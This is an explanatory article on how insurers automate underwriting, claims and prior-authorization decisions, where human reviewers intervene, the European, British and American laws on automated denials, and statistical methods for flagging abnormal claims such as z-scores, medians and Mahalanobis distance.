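# Human review and override of automated insurance decisions

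## How insurers automate decisions and where people step in

In human review of automated insurance decisions, a person who knows the field examines what an insurer's software has decided or proposed and has the authority to change it. The reviewer may be a claims adjuster, an underwriter, a nurse or a physician. Insurers now use software at nearly every stage, from quotation to payment, and rely on reviewers to catch its mistakes.

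An automated decision is a decision on an application, a price or a claim that takes effect without a person having judged the case. An adverse decision is one that goes against the customer: a denial, a reduced payment, a refusal of cover or a higher price. Many automated decisions are not adverse, since software also pays claims, and people also deny claims without using software.

### What the software produces

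Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Underwriting software estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be, and turns the estimate into a risk score or a price. *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the example of a home insurer that enters the type of house, the age of the roof and the location, and receives the probability of a loss during the policy period. Sometimes the software also accepts or refuses the applicant. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reports that US car and life insurers use AI, or plan to use it, to automate both approvals and denials.

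Claims handling starts when a customer reports a loss. The insurer must decide whether the policy covers it and how much to pay. Software extracts facts from documents, then estimates the repair cost, recommends a settlement and, in some firms, makes the final decision.

Alongside this, fraud screening scores claims by how closely they resemble earlier frauds or how far they depart from ordinary claims. Claims that score above a set threshold are flagged and go to an investigator. Cole and colleagues note that insurers also use low scores to pick out claims that can go straight to fast payment.

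In health insurance, prior authorization is the insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. Software can determine whether a treatment needs authorization, check that the medical record is complete and compare the record with clinical criteria. Insurers described all of these uses to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). The software produces either an approval or a recommendation that a nurse or physician then considers.

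### One motor claim, from report to payment

Suppose another car hits a driver's car at a junction, and she claims on her own policy. Insurers arrange the steps of such a claim differently, but this example is typical enough to show where a person could intervene.

1. She reports the accident in the insurer's app, with four photographs and a few lines of text. Software turns these into a file with a date, a place and a type of damage. A claims handler can correct the file here, and this is the cheapest place to do it, because every later step works from the same entries.
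2. Software checks the policy: whether it was in force that day, and whether it covers this driver and this kind of loss. The output is yes, no or unclear. An adjuster can read the policy wording and decide the unclear ones.
3. A fraud model produces a score. If the score is above the threshold, an investigator gets the file and can clear it. If it is below, perhaps nobody at the insurer will ever look at the claim with fraud in mind.
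4. Software routes the claim. Light damage without injury goes to a fast track, and a claim with an injury goes to an experienced adjuster. A team leader can move it.
5. An image model estimates the repair from the photographs at $2,400. An appraiser can go and look at the car. The garage may find a bent bracket behind the bumper, which no photograph shows, and ask for more.
6. Software subtracts the $500 deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder carries herself, and arrives at $1,900. An adjuster can approve the figure, change it or refuse the claim.
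7. The payment order goes to the bank. If the insurer holds payments for a day, someone who watches the queue can stop this one.
8. After payment an auditor can reopen the file. The insurer's recovery staff ask the other driver's insurer for the money back, and that insurer has its own reasons to contest the estimate. The driver can object to the amount.

US car insurers use AI in several of these steps, including assigning claims, evaluating images of damage and determining settlement amounts. Cole and colleagues report that insurers mostly build their own models for assigning and approving claims but mostly buy the ones that set settlement amounts. The adjuster at step 6 may therefore be questioning a figure from a model that nobody in her company built.

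Speed is a large part of why insurers automate decisions. A US car claim takes an average of 22.3 days to resolve, according to a J.D. Power study cited by Claims Journal. Automated estimates and routing let an insurer handle more claims with the same staff.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

People who design such systems distinguish three positions for the human, and the driver's claim can pass through all of them.

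A person in the loop must approve each case before any decision takes effect. For example, the adjuster at step 6 must release the $1,900. She can catch an error in a single claim if she checks it carefully, but this definition also includes an adjuster who accepts every recommendation without reading it.

A person on the loop watches decisions that take effect automatically and steps in when something looks wrong. The employee who monitors the payment queue at step 7 has this role. He will stop the driver's payment only if something draws his attention to it, so his usefulness depends on the signals he gets and how much time he has before the money is sent.

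A person over the loop reviews aggregate data, such as how many claims the system denied this month, what it paid on average, and how often adjusters changed its figures. She might find, for example, that the image model has underestimated every repair to one make of car since the manufacturer changed its headlamps, and she can have the model corrected or switched off. She cannot help an individual driver, because she does not see individual claims.

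The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Private Passenger Auto Survey* (2021) classifies systems by the software's role in a decision rather than the person's. "Automation" means that no human intervenes in carrying out the decision. "Augmentation" means that the model suggests an answer to a human who decides, and "support" means that it provides information without suggesting an answer. Augmentation and support both keep a person in the loop, while automation may have a person on the loop, over the loop, or not involved at all.

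These labels fit single steps better than whole claims. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), an article by the chief executive of a company that sells claims software, describes how the company's product automates the drafting of a letter, while the adjuster's side supplies the decision that the letter explains. In the driver's claim, the insurer can truthfully report that a human approves every payment, even though the five earlier steps that produced the $1,900 figure may have run without anyone involved. If the software misread the date at step 1, the adjuster sees a file that looks in order but contains the wrong date.

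### Overrides, appeals and the two kinds of error

In an override, a reviewer inside the insurer replaces the system's output with a different decision, before or after it takes effect. For example, the adjuster spots the bent bracket and raises the estimate. An appeal is a challenge to a decision by the customer or, in health insurance, by the treating provider. If the driver writes in to say that $1,900 will not cover the repair, that is an appeal, even if the same adjuster reads her letter.

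Successful appeals and overrides are worth counting separately because they have different weaknesses as evidence of wrong decisions. Few customers may appeal and win even when many decisions are wrong. Overrides occur only where the insurer has placed a reviewer, and some replace a correct output with a wrong one.

An insurer can make two kinds of error on a claim. In a wrongful denial, it refuses or underpays a claim it owed. In a wrongful payment, it pays a claim it did not owe, or pays too much.

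When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, a driver has to pay for the repair herself or drive a damaged car, and a patient may go without treatment. The customer is best placed to notice the error, but only if she knows what her policy covers, and a driver who receives a plausible sum may well assume it is correct. The error doesn't show in the insurer's accounts, where an unpaid claim looks like a saving. Some customers do notice. Delano's *Over half of EU consumers find insurance pension products poor value* reports findings from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, that claims handling is the leading source of consumer complaints about insurance in the EU, particularly in motor liability and travel cover, with complaints including delays and inadequate payments.

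The insurer bears the cost of a wrongful payment first, and its other policyholders bear it later through their premiums. The recipient has little reason to report the error, so the insurer has to look for it through audits and fraud investigations, and it has a financial motive to do so. An insurer left to its own incentives would probably search harder for wrongful payments than for wrongful denials.

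Errors in underwriting are even harder to detect. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant, she buys a policy elsewhere or goes without, and the insurer never learns whether she would have filed a claim.

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and its system decides every one before a reviewer sees it. The system gets 200 of them, or 2%, wrong. Nothing in the files distinguishes those 200 from the other 9,800, so a reviewer who opened files at random would read an average of 50 for each error found. If all 200 errors were wrongful payments of $1,900, the size of the driver's settlement, the insurer would lose $380,000 a month and probably receive no complaints. If they were wrongful denials of the same size, customers would lose that amount instead, and the insurer would hear from those who appealed.

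### How far automation has gone

Headline figures on AI in insurance mostly measure whether a firm uses the technology at all. There is much less evidence on whether firms let it make decisions without human involvement.

The NAIC surveyed four lines of insurance between 2021 and 2025.

| Line | Survey year | Insurers answering | Using AI, planning to or exploring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 2021 | 193 | 88% |
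| Homes | 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% (Humphreys) or 84% (Cole and colleagues) |

The last column includes firms that had only reached the research or prototype stage. The lines of insurance are also not quite comparable, because the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a long-established kind of regression, as AI, and the car and home surveys did not. Humphreys counts 86 of 93 health insurers that use, plan or explore AI, while Cole and colleagues count 78 of the same 93.

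Cole and colleagues find that in claims and fraud detection, AI more often supports a human decision than replaces it. Nearly half of the car insurers were already using AI as a source of information for adjusters, which was its most common use in their claims work. Several of the uses that ran without human intervention were in car insurers' sales and marketing, where a mistake does the customer little harm.

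The health survey is the most informative because it asked about approvals and denials separately. For individual health plans, 52 companies reported AI for approving prior authorizations and 9 for denying them. The gap is about as wide for group plans. Twenty-nine companies reported automatic decisions on claims that their software classified as free of fraud. These counts appear to include firms that were only planning or exploring, and Humphreys puts the figure for prior authorization in live use at 29%, the lowest of ten areas (claims adjudication is at 62%). Still, the counts show fairly clearly that insurers are more willing to automate approvals than denials. That limits the number of denials that no person has seen. The counts don't show how much a person does before signing a denial, which is the issue in the disputed American health cases.

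EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) draws on a 2023 survey of 209 insurers, half of which were using AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance. In most cases the AI suggested an answer and a human made the final decision. But the report lists the approval and denial of claims, along with chatbots and online advertising, among the uses with relatively high levels of automation. Because it groups approvals with denials, automated denials could be as rare in Europe as in the United States or considerably more common.

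The newest survey, EIOPA (2026), covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Of the 347 insurers in 25 countries that responded, nearly two-thirds were already using it, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tools, such as those that extract data from invoices and medical reports or assist underwriters, made up 64% of the reported uses. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts 84 of the 957 uses as agentic, the industry's term for systems that act with some autonomy. The examples already in production are modest: chatbots that give information about claims, and software that summarizes customers' calls. Insurers expect wider use in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as still "a core principle" among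 the respondents.

These figures count firms or uses, so they don't measure the automated share, the fraction of cases that an insurer decides without review. A firm with one automated use may apply it to a hundred claims a year or to a million. American regulators are starting to ask more detailed questions. Since March 2026, 12 states have been piloting an evaluation tool that asks insurers to list their AI systems by area of operation and distinguishes those that support, augment or automate. According to the timetable Coverager reports, companies could respond until the end of September, and the NAIC may consider adopting a revised version in November.

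## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

An insurer that pays the driver's $1,900 without human involvement faces few legal obstacles anywhere. Whether it may let software refuse her claim depends on the country. If the claim were for a hospital stay, it could also depend on the US state and on who funds her health plan.

European and British law regulate automated decisions through rules on personal data, so the rules apply to every line of insurance. American law has no such general rule and instead regulates particular decisions, mainly refusals to pay for medical treatment.

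*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles for human review in data protection law. Review before a decision can take it outside the rules on automated decisions, while review after an automated decision is a safeguard that the customer can demand. An insurer needs to know which it is providing, because an automated refusal is still automated if a reviewer first opens the file after the refusal letter has gone out.

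### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a claim has a legal effect because it determines what the customer gets under her contract. Refusing an application or charging a much higher price will often be significant enough to qualify.

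Much then depends on the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If the adjuster at step 6 of the driver's claim releases the payment without opening the photographs, the decision is solely automated under the guidelines, even though the file records a human approval.

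The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not owe her one for a decision it had not made, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

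The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* mentions that credit bureaus also send such scores to insurers. The Court's reasoning seems to apply to other scores that insurers buy. If an insurer's staff refuse nearly every claim that a vendor's fraud model scores above 0.9, the vendor's score may be the decision, no matter who signs the letter. This is an inference from a credit case, and the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Staff might also agree with the score so often because it is good. An insurer would be in a better position if it could show what its staff examined apart from the score.

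Britain wrote the test into statute in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the result.

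The Act does not define "meaningful". But it uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. This suggests that an unused opportunity to intervene does not count as meaningful involvement for an insurer. The government can settle particular cases by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

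### When software may decide alone

An insurer in the EU can make a solely automated decision with significant effects on any of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorizes it, or the customer has given explicit consent. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes a tiered assessment in which the insurer needs both a general legal basis for processing personal data and one of these Article 22 exceptions.

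The word "necessary" makes the contract exception difficult to apply. An insurer can argue that it needs automated acceptance to sell travel cover online at 2 a.m. Its argument is weaker for automatically refusing a large claim, since an adjuster could decide the claim within a few days. The exception also does not apply to people who have no contract with the insurer, such as a pedestrian who claims against the liability cover of the driver who injured them.

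The rules are stricter for health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the customer. This affects life insurance applications with a medical questionnaire and motor claims that include an injury.

Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the customer can obtain human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to meaningful information about how it was made. In a 2025 ruling against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit bureau, the Court of Justice held that this requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

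In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would let an insurer rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision, which would remove most of the argument about necessity. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments then circulated a draft compromise, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it no longer appeared to include the changes to the structure of Article 22. An insurer designing a review process should work from the existing text and watch the negotiations.

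Article 22 lets national law authorize automated decisions, and Germany has done so for insurance claims. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act permits a solely automated decision on benefits under an insurance contract in two situations, according to the unofficial translation in DATUREX's *§ 37 BDSG*.

In one case, the insurer grants the request. Software may then decide alone and use health data. This also covers the injured pedestrian, since the rule does not require her to have a contract.

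In the other, the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment. German private health insurers, for example, check doctors' bills against a statutory fee schedule. Software may reduce a bill on that basis, but the insurer must tell the customer, no later than when it notifies her of the decision, that she can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result.

Section 37 does not permit other automated refusals, and that seems to include partial ones. If a German driver claims €2,600 and software awards €1,900, the insurer has not granted her request, so it needs either one of the general exceptions or a person to decide. The section covers only benefits, so it does not apply to decisions on applications or prices.

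GDV, the German insurers' association, has been trying to keep and enlarge this permission. Its *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, addresses section 37 along with the rules on scoring. An earlier GDV position paper opposed deleting the permission for granted claims. The 2026 scoring reform did not change section 37, but according to HBDI's *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), a further bill to amend the Act was before the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, in June 2026.

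That scoring reform was Germany's response to the SCHUFA ruling. It adds section 37a to the Act from 20 November 2026. The section permits automated decisions that use scores of a person's ability and willingness to pay, or scores of her future behaviour that serve to decide on a contract with her. It bars calculating these scores from health data, age, sex, name, address, bank transactions or social network data.

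A car insurer that could not use age or address would lose two of its main pricing factors. According to the legal affairs committee's explanation in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), special rules on risk assessment in insurance remain unaffected to the extent that they govern solely automated decisions. It is less clear what happens where no such rule exists.

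Under section 37a, a customer can contest a decision that rests on such a score, state her view and have a natural person decide. To estimate the cost, the committee assumed about 20,000 challenges a year, mostly about creditworthiness, and 15 minutes of staff time for each. Those 15 minutes include gathering the data and drafting the reply, which leaves little time to reconsider the case.

British law now allows most automated decisions as long as the safeguards are in place, a change Erskine-Fox describes as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework. A British insurer that uses no sensitive data may let software refuse the driver's claim. The insurer must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

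For health data, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps a restriction close to the European one. The insurer needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or authorized by law. Earlier British legislation lists insurance purposes as a possible ground of public interest, so life and health insurers may be able to use automated decisions without consent.

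### What overseers must be able to do

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies some uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. In insurance, the high-risk uses are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. Claims handling, fraud detection, and the pricing of car and home insurance are not classified as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

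- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies in how it works
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The insurer that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Before first using a system to price life or health insurance, the insurer must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe its human oversight in that assessment.

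The AI Act does not require a person to approve each price. An insurer could satisfy Article 14 by having someone monitor prices as they go out, provided that person can spot a bad price and stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies, and for a life insurance application with health data, its requirement for consent or human involvement may be harder to meet than Article 14.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. On 7 May 2026, the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). The amending law entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for life and health insurance systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026).

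For the remaining uses, including nearly every step of the driver's claim, the main European document is EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). It sets out how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI and creates no new requirements. Its expectations rise with the possible harm, so a system that acts autonomously, affects many customers or is used for a compulsory line such as motor liability needs closer control than an internal document search.

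The Opinion assigns responsibilities to particular parts of the insurer:

- **The board** answers for the overall use of AI. Its members need to know how the firm uses the systems and what could go wrong, and they set the policy and communicate it internally.
- **Compliance and audit** verify that the systems comply with laws and regulations.
- **The data protection officer** verifies that the systems process personal data lawfully.
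- **The actuarial function** controls the systems within its own field, such as those behind the calculation of reserves.
- **Other relevant staff** receive training suited to their roles, and their oversight should help to find and reduce bias.

The insurer should write these roles down together with its escalation procedures. It may outsource some of the oversight work, but it remains responsible for that work and for the systems it has bought. If a vendor withholds details as trade secrets, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits and testing by the insurer. This matters for the driver's settlement figure, which may well come from a model the insurer has bought.

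Where an insurer cannot fully explain a system's output, as with models that read images, EIOPA's Opinion accepts more human oversight as compensation, but this is hard to put into practice. A reviewer who cannot find out why the model estimated $2,400 can check only the result, by sending an appraiser to the car or comparing the estimate with the garage's quotation. More oversight of an opaque model therefore has to mean access to independent evidence, which the Opinion does not spell out.

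EIOPA's opinion on AI governance does not require a person to review any particular refusal. EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors are applying the opinion in August 2027, two years after its publication.

### American rules on denials

American insurance regulation comes mainly from the states. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have issued it to their insurers in some form. The bulletin covers all lines of insurance. Decisions made with AI must meet the same legal standards as any others, and each insurer should have a written programme for controlling its systems. How strict those controls should be depends partly on how much a person is involved in the final decision.

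The bulletin does not require a person to review anything. Its term "adverse consumer outcome" is also narrower than "adverse decision" as defined here, because it covers only outcomes that violate a regulatory standard and so excludes correct denials.

Older law also bears on the driver's case. Many states prohibit insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. An automated refusal could break that rule if the software considered too little information, but the rule does not specify whether a person must investigate.

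Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Before a plan refuses all or part of a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the request. Since 2024, a federal rule has required the reviewer to have expertise in a field of medicine that suits the treatment, though not necessarily the treating doctor's own specialty. If the patient appeals, a physician who took no part in the first decision must reconsider it.

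The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, issued guidance in February 2024 saying that plans may use algorithms to assist with a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. If software predicts that patients like her need 14 days in a nursing facility, the plan cannot stop paying on day 14 because of that prediction alone and must first assess her condition. Patients have sued insurers over whether such reviews were genuine.

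California went further with SB 1120, which has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity since January 2025. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. Software used in the review must consider the patient's own clinical history and cannot rely solely on group data.

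Several states followed, and small differences in wording change what a reviewer has to do:

- **Texas**, since September 2025, bars the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".
- **Maryland**, since October 2025, has rules close to California's.
- **Nebraska**, since January 2026, forbids insurers to use an AI algorithm as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care.
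- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment.

A physician might read the software's recommended denial, look briefly at the record and agree. In Nebraska the denial is probably lawful, since the algorithm was not its sole basis. In Texas the insurer would have to show that the recommendation played no part in making the decision. In Arizona the denial's legality would depend on whether the physician's judgment was independent.

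State insurance law does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than half of Americans with employer health coverage. Federal law requires these plans to consult a qualified health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment. A patient is therefore guaranteed a clinician's review only if she appeals.

A Florida bill would have required a qualified human professional to make every decision to deny an insurance claim, in whole or in part, after analysing the facts independently of the software. It would have covered property and car claims as well as health claims. The bill failed, so the strict American rules still apply almost exclusively to medical care.

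Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens states with the loss of some federal funding.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute also does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. An insurer that stopped its physician reviews because it expected a federal change would be breaking the state laws now in force.

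### The rules compared

| Rule | Decisions covered | Who must review | Before or after the decision | Qualification required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person acting for the insurer, if the customer asks | After; meaningful review beforehand takes the decision outside the rule | Authority and competence to change the decision, under the guidelines |
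| Germany, section 37 | Benefits under an insurance contract | Nobody if the insurer grants the claim; a person on request if fee rules reduce it | After | None stated |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | People whom the insurer assigns to oversee the system | While the system is in use | Competence, training and authority |
| EIOPA Opinion | Other AI uses in insurance | Board, control functions and relevant staff | Throughout the system's life | Training suited to the role |
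| UK, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A person acting for the insurer, if the customer asks | After | None stated |
| NAIC model bulletin | All regulated decisions that use AI | No reviewer of individual cases | No set point | None |
| Medicare Advantage | Full or partial denials on medical necessity | Physician or other appropriate health professional | Before | Expertise suited to the treatment |
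| California, SB 1120 | Denial, delay or modification on medical necessity | Licensed physician or other licensed professional | Before | Competence in the clinical issue |
| Arizona | Denials on medical necessity | Medical director | Before | Independent medical judgment |

Among the rules discussed here, only the American health rules require a specialist to review every adverse decision they cover. European and British law cover far more kinds of decision, but often leave it to the customer to ask for a person to be involved.

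### Why denials need a person and approvals do not

Article 22 and its British successor formally apply to favourable decisions too. Britain's general rule, which binds insurers, covers any legal effect, whereas its separate rules for the police cover only adverse effects. Including favourable decisions makes little practical difference, because a customer who has received what she asked for has nothing to contest. German law, which permits automated decisions that grant a claim, and the American laws on medical denials distinguish explicitly between favourable and adverse decisions.

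Legislators have good reasons to reserve denials for a person while allowing automatic approvals. Insurers already have a motive to look for wrongful payments, but a patient whose treatment is wrongly denied may lack the money or health to fight the decision. Automatic approvals also spare customers a wait.

Letting software approve requests without human review saves a lot of labour. Suppose a health insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and its software can safely approve 8,500. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the other 1,500 takes 250 hours, the work of fewer than two full-time physicians. Reviewing all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, the work of more than ten. If the law also required a person to review approvals, the insurer would have to hire more physicians or shorten each review, and patients with contested cases might get less attention.

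An approval can still harm a patient if it leads to an operation she did not need. Such mistaken approvals are harder to find if no person sees approved cases.

Requiring a person only for denials also affects what reviewers learn. A physician who receives only the 1,500 requests that the software would not approve has no ordinary approvals for comparison. If nine in ten of her cases deserve a denial, she may come to expect denials and read the tenth case less carefully. Mixing some approved cases into her queue would help, but it would add work that no denial law requires.

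Which decisions require a person also depends on what counts as a denial. The driver's insurer can record the $1,900 as an approved claim even though the repair costs $2,600. It can also ask for more documents or move her claim to a slower queue without denying it. California's rule covers delaying or modifying medical care as well as denying it, but no equivalent American rule protects the driver.

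Differences in speed can also hide unfair treatment. If software immediately approved 90% of claims from one district but only 60% from another, and adjusters eventually paid nearly all the rest, the denial rates would be almost equal, but customers in the second district would be four times as likely to wait. Only a comparison that included the immediate approvals would reveal this difference.

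## Detecting cases and outputs that look abnormal

American health law requires a reviewer to read every denial of certain kinds. For most other decisions, the insurer has to choose which files to review, and it needs to choose better than chance. At the hypothetical insurer with 200 errors among 10,000 claims, a reviewer checking files at random would read about 50 for each error found. If software could pick out 500 files containing 100 of the errors, the reviewer would read five for each error found, though the other 100 errors would still go through.

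An outlier is a case or an output that differs greatly from what past data would predict. Insurers search for outliers partly because they have few confirmed mistakes or frauds to learn from. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) explains that insurers lack the resources to investigate most claims and that fraudsters keep changing tactics. A supervised method learns from past cases labelled as fraudulent or honest, while an unsupervised method needs no labels and looks only for cases that differ from the rest. The same paper warns that some frauds look normal and some unusual claims are honest. Similarly, software can decide a strange claim correctly and an ordinary one wrongly.

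### Inputs, outputs, rules and totals

A detector can test four different things, and an insurer that tests only one of them will miss whole classes of mistake.

Before the model produces any output, the insurer can check whether the input resembles the data on which the model was built. Suppose a customer wants to insure a thatched house from 1820, and the pricing model was trained on houses from modern estates. The model will still return a price, and the price may look ordinary, but there is reason to doubt it because nothing in the training data supports it.

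Another check compares the output with outputs for similar cases. For example, an image model might estimate $2,400 to repair a dented door on one car and $900 for the same damage on another car of the same model and age. Both inputs are ordinary, so a test of inputs would flag neither. To catch the gap, the insurer must decide which cases count as similar. *Isolation-based conditional anomaly detection on mixed-attribute data to uncover workers' compensation fraud*, by Stripling, Baesens and colleagues, uses this conditional method to look for values that are odd given the circumstances of the case.

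Hard rules can detect some abnormal cases without statistics. For example, a payment must not exceed the policy limit, and a repair cannot predate the accident. A case that breaks such a rule almost certainly contains an error, either in the decision or in the record, so the software can hold the payment until someone has reviewed the case. Such rules catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

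Finally, the insurer can watch totals, which may reveal a problem even when no single denial looks odd. Suppose it decides 2,500 claims a week and usually denies 8% of them, or 200. Chance alone moves that number by about 14 in a typical week. A week with 260 denials is 60 above the usual number, more than four times the typical variation, so something has probably changed. The cause may be a faulty software update, or a flood that brought in hundreds of claims for damage the policies exclude.

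Totals matter because a model can fail without obvious signs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes how a model's performance can decline when incoming data change, even while processor and memory use stay normal. The review also found that many studies propose monitoring designs but fewer test them in realistic conditions, so an insurer that buys such a monitor should try it on its own past failures.

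### The standard-deviation rule

The simplest statistical test checks one number at a time. The insurer computes the mean of past values and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean. It then subtracts the mean from the new value and divides by the standard deviation. The result, often called z, is how many standard deviations the new value lies above or below the mean. The rule flags any case where z is above 3 or below −3. If the values follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the rule will flag about 27 of every 10,000 correct claims.

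Insurance amounts seldom follow a normal curve. Most repairs are cheap and a few are very expensive, so a rule that flags amounts more than three standard deviations from the average flags many legitimate large repairs and hardly any underpayments. For example, if the average insured car is worth $18,000 and the standard deviation is $6,000, a car's value would have to be below zero to be flagged as too low. Taking logarithms of the amounts first often helps.

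Extreme values can also go undetected because they are included in the mean and standard deviation used to check them. Suppose a garage sends five estimates of $2,000, $2,100, $2,200, $2,300 and $20,000. The last one raises the mean to $5,720 and the standard deviation to about $7,980, so it is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. In a group of ten or fewer, no value, however extreme, can be three standard deviations from the group's own mean.

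Extreme values have less effect on the median, the middle value of the sorted list. Here the median is $2,200, and the last estimate is nine times that. Thomo, Koja and Elezi (2026), in *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*, use medians to screen Albanian doctors whose prescriptions the public insurer reimburses. They divide each doctor's figures by the median for the doctor's own primary-care centre and combine nine indicators, most of them ratios of this kind, into a score from 0 to 100. Half of the 30 centres had fewer than five doctors, so a three-deviation rule applied within those centres could never have flagged anyone.

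### Mahalanobis distance and a worked claim

Testing each number separately misses unusual combinations. For example, a customer might claim $5,000 to repair a car worth $6,000. If the insurer's average repair costs $3,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, this repair is 2 standard deviations above average. Using the car values given above, the car's value is 2 standard deviations below average. The three-deviation rule would flag neither figure.

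Expensive cars usually cost more to repair, though, and in this insurer's data the correlation between the two figures is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. An expensive repair to a cheap car goes against the pattern. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average after allowing for such correlations. For two variables with correlation r, the squared distance is:

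D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

With z₁ = 2, z₂ = −2 and r = 0.6, the middle term is +4.8 because the two z values have opposite signs. The squared distance is (4 + 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 20. If the two variables jointly follow a normal distribution, 99.9% of claims have a squared distance below 13.8, and only about one in 22,000 exceeds 20. The software therefore flags the claim.

A $5,000 repair to a car worth $30,000 is 2 standard deviations above average in both repair cost and car value. The middle term is now −4.8 and the squared distance is 5, which about 8% of claims exceed. The standard-deviation rule treats this claim and the previous one alike.

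The 20 comes from the gap between the two z values. Repair cost and car value tend to rise together, so the gap is usually small, with a standard deviation of about 0.89. In the invented claim the gap is 4, or roughly 4.5 standard deviations, and 4.5 squared is about 20.

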